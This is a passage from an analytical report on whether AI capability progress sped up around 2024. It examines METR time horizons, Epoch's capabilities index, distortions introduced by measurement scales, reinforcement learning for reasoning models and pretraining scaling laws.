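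Errors shared across models lengthen the wait before analysts can tell whether a trend has broken. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, separately for each model. Part of each interval therefore reflects the choice of tasks, which is much the same for every model. A shared error that affects only tasks of a certain length can change the slope of the trend.

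*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's estimated horizon considerably. If those tasks happen to suit the new models, the estimates for all of them will be too high. If such shared errors make up half the variance in the estimates, averaging any number of models released around the same time cannot bring the standard error below 0.5 doublings, and the gap takes at least nine months to reach two standard errors. Uncertainty about the old slope makes the wait longer.

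Ho and colleagues used artificial data to measure how long it takes to detect a change in trend. They simulated AI models and benchmarks, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date and ran their fitting method on the resulting scores. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. The simulations had much more data than is available for the time horizon. A typical one had 600 models over ten years, with noise equivalent to about 0.27 doublings. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did, and raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

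This speed came with false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. It counted any fitted slope ratio above a fixed threshold as an acceleration, without testing for statistical significance. Ho and colleagues therefore recommended it only as a prompt for further investigation. On the real index, the method gave a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

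The actual delay was closer to the 8 to 13 months in the worked example. Kwa and colleagues first suggested in March 2025 that horizons might be growing faster, 11 months after the breakpoint that Epoch AI later found in the index. Epoch AI published its own test another nine months later.

Forecasters faced the same problem again in November 2026. In September, Epoch AI had published a trend line and 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting reasoning model at each date up to January 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), close to the line. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier reasoning trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The September line was at 168 that week, with the top of its interval at 174, and the model was about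 five months ahead of the line.

Even if the trend has not changed, the next record should land above such an interval about one time in twenty. The method behind the index has also changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with new estimates of uncertainty, so newer scores may not be exactly comparable with the September interval. The September trend line reaches 174 in about April 2027. If no model beats Fable 5.2 before then, its score was probably an outlier or a level shift. Several new records over the winter would instead point to another change of slope.

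## How far the measuring scale creates the break

All of those tests assume that one unit on the vertical axis represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If it doesn't, the scale can produce a bend in the measured trend even when the underlying ability improves steadily.

Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months, and each unit normally doubles the time horizon. Suppose also that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly harder for an AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks can then almost do the 30-minute ones, so one more unit of ability doubles the horizon nearly four times. The chart shows the horizon growing much faster during those six months, although ability has grown no faster than before. Once models have passed this stretch, the horizon goes back to doubling every six months.

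An easy stretch therefore produces a level shift. The scale would produce a lasting slope change only if it exaggerated all progress above some point relative to progress below it. METR's tasks contain an easy stretch. There is weaker evidence for the second distortion, but that distortion is more serious and could also affect the ECI.

### The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026 Fithian, working with Drew Nguyen, re-estimated the abilities of 26 models from their results on METR's 228 tasks. Where METR's formula assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, the re-analysis let the data determine the shape:

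$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that model $j$ completes task $i$, $\alpha_j$ reflects the model's ability, $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty and $T_i$ is the time it takes a human. The function $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, and here it never falls. The last two terms let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The approach belongs to item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers.

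The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. To check the curve, Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. The curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

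The best models crossed this stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds and GPT-4, from March 2023, at 4 minutes. By December 2024, o1 was past 30 minutes. About 70% of the doublings during the fast growth between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place below 30 minutes, as one would expect if the scale had created that fast growth.

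However, the flat stretch barely distorts METR's published horizons. METR fits each model's results on tasks of every length, so a 10-minute horizon depends on much more than the 10-minute tasks. When Fithian rescaled the abilities $\alpha_j$ and compared them with METR's horizons, the two were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.996$). The horizons span about 15 doublings, so the typical difference is roughly a quarter of a doubling. METR's chart in effect shows ability on its tasks, and the 2024 speed-up still appears on it.

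Growth outside the easy stretch also sped up. The horizon doubled about every 7.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when it was almost always below 2 minutes, and about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, when it was always above 30 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's o3, which came between the two Claude models, at around 110 minutes. The easy stretch probably accounts for less than one of the 3.4 doublings between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for none of the growth since.

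### Capability has no natural unit

Fithian's scale measures ability by the logarithm of the odds of success on METR's tasks, but equal steps on that scale need not be equal amounts of capability. The ECI also relies on a logistic curve, on which improving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as about the same gain as improving from 88% to 95%. The choice of curve is a convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well.

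Hours are a poor unit of capability, even though they seem more concrete. By Cotra's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that one routine update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was one and a quarter of the 14 or so doublings since GPT-2, which seems much more reasonable. The time people take also tends to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so exponential growth in the horizon may correspond to steady growth in ability.

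Temperature once had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently and thermometers made with them disagree between their fixed points. Physicists eventually found a theory that defined equal steps of temperature. AI capability has no such theory, and benchmark results mostly show only which of two models is better. Stretching and squeezing the axis can turn any curve that keeps rising into a straight line without changing the order of the models, so a claim that progress accelerated is always relative to a particular scale.

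Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the choice of scale. If one developer takes six months to get from one score to another and a second takes a year to cover the same range, the first was faster on any scale that keeps models in the same order. Progress at the frontier can't be compared this way between 2022 and 2025, because the best models pass through each range of scores only once.

### Whether the ECI and the time horizon share a distortion

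The ECI and the time horizon both show faster growth from about 2024. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that AI progress actually sped up if both scales began to overstate progress at about the same time.

METR's suite combines single-step tasks with longer ones that mostly require many steps in sequence. Suppose a model's reliability at each step rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate rises by the same 5 points on single-step tasks, but triples from 12% to 36% on a 20-step task where every step must go right. Even in log-odds, which the fitted formulas use, the gain on the long task is almost twice as large. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore produce a shallow trend on the short tasks and a lasting, steeper trend on the long ones.

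The ECI may have changed in a similar way. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. On average, the new benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. As such tests make up more of the index, what it measures as general ability shifts towards what reasoning models do best. The ECI's formula gives every benchmark its own slope, which should correct for differences in sharpness, but only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shape.

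Fithian's re-analysis can't rule this out because it assumes that all tasks have the same sharpness and that one number per model and one per task describe the results well enough.

The main reply is that the speed-up also appears in Epoch AI's mathematics index and remains when the data are prepared and the curves fitted in different ways. But these methods mostly reuse the same results, so a distortion in the tasks would affect them all. The mathematics index also uses benchmarks that feed into the ECI, and only one of them dates from before 2024. That older benchmark separates models less sharply than the newer benchmarks do, so the mathematics index has the same weakness as the ECI.

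METR's tasks are not a random sample of work either. *How to game the METR plot* found that most of the tasks taking 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI had openly targeted these abilities. Developers can write practice material for such tasks or buy it from specialist suppliers. Training on it would make models genuinely better at those tasks, but not necessarily at other work. WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so it avoids the problem of joining old tests to new ones.

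The timing fits the shared-distortion argument less well. GPT-4 had already moved beyond the single-step tasks in March 2023. If the longer tasks exaggerate progress, its successors should have risen quickly from then on, yet the horizon hardly moved for 14 months. Ability itself must have nearly stalled, so part of the 2024 speed-up was the end of that stall. The distortion could still have made the recovery look steeper than it was. These data alone are not enough to measure how much steeper, because the older models fail nearly all the long tasks and so give no earlier rate of progress for comparison. The agreement between the two measures is best treated as somewhat stronger evidence than one measure alone, but much weaker than two independent measures would provide.

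### Horizons inside companies

Records of work inside AI companies provide a different kind of check, because researchers choose the recorded tasks to get their work done, not to distinguish between models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use coding agents, grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the November report's success rates for work that agents completed without help. The table adds the horizons that METR's formula would imply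 if the two groups of tasks took about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are far shorter than the benchmark figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at 80% success, using data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

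Naam also compared the companies' horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. The larger ratio partly reflects Anthropic's lead, since it compares Anthropic's model with work done using OpenAI's. The 26.7 hours was also converted from the ECI, not measured. If METR's 80% horizon had kept growing at its recent pace, it would have reached only four or five hours by September.

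The 33-fold ratio is fairer because it matches the models, but it still compares times measured in different ways. METR's task lengths mostly come from people new to the task, who can take up to 18 times as long as those who maintain the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, this difference alone could explain much of the gap. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Those for visual computer use, for example, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job an AI can reliably take over at work, but it is little help in judging whether the benchmark trend has the right slope.

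Growth rates matter more than levels for this question. In the table, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. If success had fallen off with task length as quickly in October as in March, the doubling time would be between 3.8 and 4.6 months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was about seven months and its recent one is 3.6, so the internal data support growth faster than the old trend, though perhaps not as fast as the new one. The data cover only 2026 and can't show when the pace changed.

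There is much less progress at 80% success. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations implied, and the table shows an increase of only three minutes in seven months. The table's estimate is rough because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. An agent may lack access to a system it needs, or the request may be too vague for anyone to fulfil. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, it must complete all the rest. The 80% horizon could then barely move while models improved considerably. But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has also widened on METR's tasks, which METR checks for such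 faults, so impossible tasks are probably not the only reason the gap has widened.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also have affected the growth rate, as The Rundown AI points out. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI had found that researchers were using agents more for monitoring runs, which would raise the average success rate even without better models. But if those were the only two kinds of work, over 40% of all tasks would have had to switch from inference coding to run checks to explain the whole 23-point rise on tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI also reported that researchers were delegating more complex work over time, which would have lowered the average.

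### Forecasting the date of a score

A forecaster who only needs to know when a model will reach a given score can mostly ignore whether the scale created the break. Suppose the question is when METR will first report a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The answer depends on how fast reported horizons grow, and those include any distortion in the scale. If the distortion that steepened the line also applies to the tasks ahead, the steeper line is the right one to extend, and removing the distortion would make the forecast worse.

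The scale could create a break at task lengths that models have not reached yet. Fithian sees no reason for the relation between human time and difficulty to stay nearly straight for longer tasks, and thinks another unusually flat or steep stretch is quite plausible. Going from a horizon of 40 hours (a working week) to 167 hours (a working month) requires about two doublings, which take seven and a half months at METR's latest rate. If each of those two doublings needs twice as much improvement as the doublings before 40 hours, they will take 15 months. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally hard for an AI, a single new model could go from the first horizon to the second.

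## How reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the slope

The usual explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is that developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. That explains much of it, but growth had already picked up a few months before the first reasoning model came out.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

Most of what outsiders know about this training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. At each training step, R1-Zero tried 32 problems 16 times each. These were mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check, for example by running code against test cases. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and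 the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

The algorithm then compares the 16 attempts at a problem with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has −0.6. If all 16 fail, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that can already sometimes solve some of the problems.

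R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult US mathematics exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew steadily longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches without being taught to, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often when rechecking a step. Attempts in which the model caught its own mistakes presumably ended in right answers more often, so training reinforced the habit.

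OpenAI had reported similar gains four months earlier in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the same exam, with one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%. The accuracy of o1 rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. It scored 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

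Self-correction is especially valuable on long tasks. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is about 7 steps at 90% reliability and about 14 at 95%. So a model that makes a mistake on one step in ten but fixes half of its mistakes can handle tasks about twice as long as one that fixes none. Real tasks are less regular, but Kwa and colleagues also named better recovery from mistakes as a main reason for the growth in time horizons.

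In this simple model, each halving of the uncorrected errors doubles the horizon. Learning to self-correct could therefore produce a one-time jump of one or two doublings. To raise the growth rate permanently, training has to keep halving uncorrected errors faster than earlier methods did.

### Three changes that arrived together

Epoch AI pointed out that three changes came within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models began to write out their reasoning and use more inference compute. Separating the effects would require an experiment that varies one of these and holds the others fixed. A few public results come close to this.

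In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared a reasoning model with its base model at the same answer length and found that reinforcement learning had made the model noticeably better. The training also let the model make good use of answers about 30 times as long, and this extra length improved its performance much more.

But the extra length would have been little use without the training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. Each change makes the other more valuable, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

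Models can also learn to write out their reasoning with very little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning the figure was less than 0.01%. Both models had impressive benchmark scores, but they had first learned to imitate reasoning generated by other models. They therefore show only that a model can copy good reasoning with little compute, and discovering it may take more.

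Longer answers cannot explain all of the later progress. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of words) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score.

The combined effect of the changes is easier to measure because some developers released versions of a model with and without built-in reasoning. The table compares Epoch AI's ECI scores for three such pairs.

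| Model | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (December 2024, January 2025) | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024, January 2025) | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

Each score could be off by several points, but a typical gap of around 5 points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. A developer gets this level shift when it first turns a base model into a reasoning model.

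OpenAI's models kept improving after that first jump. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. The ECI rose by 21 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, over three times the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. If the analysts are right about the base model, most of that rise came from continued work on reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. That is good evidence that the new methods also raised the growth rate, at least for a while.

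### The speed-up before o1-preview

Reasoning models came too late to explain the start of the faster growth in the ECI, whose best breakpoint is in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The timing fits better for the time horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the time horizon's acceleration to October 2024, a month after that release. Part of the mismatch comes from the fitting method.

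But models without built-in reasoning were also improving quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 3.5 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3 Opus, released less than four months earlier. Its October version was only about 2 points behind o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the top score among non-reasoning models rose by about 11 points a year.

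One possible reason is that developers were using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers before they trained models to reason at length. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. Claude models also did better on coding than their general ability predicted, as one would expect if Anthropic had used such training. But more code in the pretraining data could have had the same effect, and developers have disclosed too little about their methods to settle the question.

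Reasoning models may also have helped train non-reasoning ones. Five of the nine non-reasoning models that set records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 came out after o1-preview. Their developers could have trained them on reasoning written by stronger models, as Nvidia and Microsoft did with their own models. This can't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the other models from spring 2024.

A third possibility is that growth returned to normal after the stall that followed GPT-4. Other developers were catching up with OpenAI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google repeatedly took the record from one another.

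The early scores are too imprecise to say how much each of these contributed.

### Why the boost might be temporary

A new training method can steepen a trend for a while because it starts out using little compute. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that its compute grows tenfold a year while pretraining compute stays the same. Suppose also that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, which is roughly the pattern in OpenAI's charts for o1.

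| Year | Reinforcement learning compute (pretraining = 100) | Total training compute | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute together only double total training compute, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. If a developer's total training compute grows about fourfold a year, reinforcement learning can't keep growing tenfold once it makes up half of the total, and has to slow to about fourfold as well.

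When yearly growth in reinforcement learning slows from tenfold to fourfold, the yearly gain from it falls by 40%, because a fourfold increase is 0.6 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale. The fall is larger if the earlier growth was faster. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and released it about four months after o1. That pace amounts to three tenfold increases a year, and slowing from that to a fourfold increase would cut the yearly gain by 80%.

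The date of the slowdown depends on how fast pretraining compute grows. If reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year, it catches up in two years if pretraining compute stays flat, but in five if pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. At the pace from o1 to o3, it catches up in about ten months, even with that fourfold growth.

The starting ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model and cost around $1 million. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* contrasts this with the tens of millions of dollars that leading developers often spend on pretraining a single model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the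 ratio at only 3.75% for R1-Zero. At the pace from o1 to o3, reinforcement learning compute would grow enough to close the gap between the two estimates in just three months.

### Two forecasts of a slowdown

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing at the pace from o1 to o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". Its growth would then fall to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well. Progress could slow sooner if developers ran out of suitable problems. It could also stay fast after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms already accounted for most of it.

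Ord made a more pessimistic argument that October. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning gave about half the gain for the same increase in compute, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 shows a similar rate.

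Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimated that an equivalent improvement from reinforcement learning would take roughly a million times as much compute. One reason is that pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives feedback only once for thousands of tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

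Developers could accept such poor returns because reinforcement learning had started with very little compute. But a chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had already used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought other leading developers were close behind. He thought they might get one more large gain from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

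Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this evidence was thin. Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better algorithms can make the slope much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common alternative. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, also predicted that the boost would fade, with growth probably slowing that year or the next, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

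### Progress through 2026

Reinforcement learning seems to have caught up with pretraining in compute for at least some models, such as Grok 4 and Cursor's coding model Composer 1.5. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for the previous version, and that the later stages of training took more compute than pretraining the base model.

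The expected slowdown is much harder to find. The table divides the ECI record for reasoning models into three periods of about seven months.

| Period | Record at start and end | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | o1-mini to o3 | 10.4 | 18 |
| April to November 2025 | o3 to Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 10 |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 9.4 | 17 |

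Growth slowed in the middle of 2025, but the scores are uncertain by two or three points, which could account for much of the slowdown. The slowdown didn't last. GPT-6 Astra was close to the trend line in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was above it in November. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is about the same as in 2025.

Epoch AI was therefore right that progress could continue after compute growth slowed, but the slowdown it considered possible had not appeared 18 months after the forecast. Ord's main argument was about cost, and fast progress can't refute it because developers may be paying far more for that progress. Ord also suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That now looks too pessimistic, although renewed gains from pretraining may be part of the reason.

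The best evidence for a temporary boost comes from the 80% time horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the chart showed a rapid rise from reinforcement learning, followed by a return to the old slope after o3. METR's published figures partly support this. The 80% horizon doubled almost five times in a year, from about half a minute for Claude 3 Opus to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over the next year it doubled only about twice, to about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a doubling every five or six months, not much faster than the original seven-month trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests that the faster growth has lasted longer at 50% success than at 80%.

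### How returns to reinforcement learning diminish

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how performance grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. For example, if $B$ is 0.5, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 76% of the gain and 100 times gives 91%. For one model, a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the rest.

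The equation applies to a fixed model, method and set of problems. Under those conditions, reinforcement learning produces a level shift, spread over the time developers take to scale it up. The slope of the broader trend can stay high only if developers keep changing the model, the method or the problems.

Developers can raise the ceiling on the share of problems a model solves by using a better method. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Developers can also add new kinds of problems, and Epoch AI reports that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into areas beyond mathematics and coding.

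A better base model also improves the results of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining ended up stronger and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on mathematical text. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes Cursor's finding that lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning in its own coding model. Better pretraining can therefore restore some of the returns that Ord expected to run out.

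Pretraining and reinforcement learning still share a limited compute budget, and studies differ on how to divide it. For the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues tested this way, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), that share rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most compute. Neither result comes from a model near the frontier.

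Reinforcement learning may also be limited by what the base model can already do. If it only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it can already produce, each base model can improve only by a fixed amount. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found evidence for and against this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2. With 1,024 attempts per problem, trained models often solved fewer problems than their base models, especially in mathematics. However, about 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On a task that the base model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

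The chess study found a similar mixture. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent. The distinction matters less for long tasks, because once a model usually gets each step right, it can finish jobs that it would almost never have finished before, even if it has learned no new steps.

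### A level shift and a slope change

The evidence favours both a level shift and a slope change. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was about 5 ECI points above the line for non-reasoning models. With that jump but growth still at the recent non-reasoning rate of 11 points a year, the ECI record would have reached about 156 in June 2026. With faster growth but no jump, it would have reached about 157. Claude Fable 5 actually scored 162.5. By then, the jump and the faster growth had each contributed roughly half of the lead over the non-reasoning line. This split is approximate because it extends that line well beyond the single year of data behind it.

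The jump clearly came from the move to reasoning models. The cause of the lasting slope change is less certain, because growth stayed fast even after reinforcement learning had become more than a small part of the training budget in at least some models. Most likely, growth stayed fast because developers kept finding better methods and new kinds of problems, and building stronger base models, as the returns from earlier ones diminished. Extending the post-2024 line assumes they will keep doing so.

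## Whether returns to pretraining slowed and then recovered

Stronger base models come mostly from better pretraining, and in late 2024 many people in the industry doubted that pretraining could improve models much further. Excluding one very large model, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between early 2023 and the end of 2025. In early 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, but the ECI's growth rate did not change to match.

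### The scaling law

A model's loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2.5, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore also called "log-perplexity".

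The loss falls with training compute in a regular way:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

In the equation $L = E + A/C^\alpha$, $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the compute used for pretraining. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because it can't know, for example, what name a novelist will give the next character. $A/C^\alpha$ is the reducible loss, where $A$ sets its size and $\alpha$ determines how quickly it shrinks with extra compute. Developers can fit the curve to small models and extend it to large ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

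Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase requires ten times as much additional compute and removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute. Diminishing returns are part of the law, so they are not evidence that it has failed. Measured exponents vary with the data and the fitting method. OpenAI researchers measured about 0.05 in 2020, using a version of the law without $E$. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study implies about 0.15. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss.

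People have used "slowdown" to mean three things. One is that ten times the compute reduces loss by less than the 11% the scaling law predicts. A fault in the training run could cause this. A shortage of text could too, because the law assumes that developers train on more text as compute grows, roughly three times as much for ten times the compute according to the Chinchilla results.

Progress also slows if compute grows more slowly, even when the scaling law holds exactly. At $\alpha = 0.05$, fourfold annual growth in compute removes 6.7% of the reducible loss each year, but 1.5-fold growth removes only 2%.

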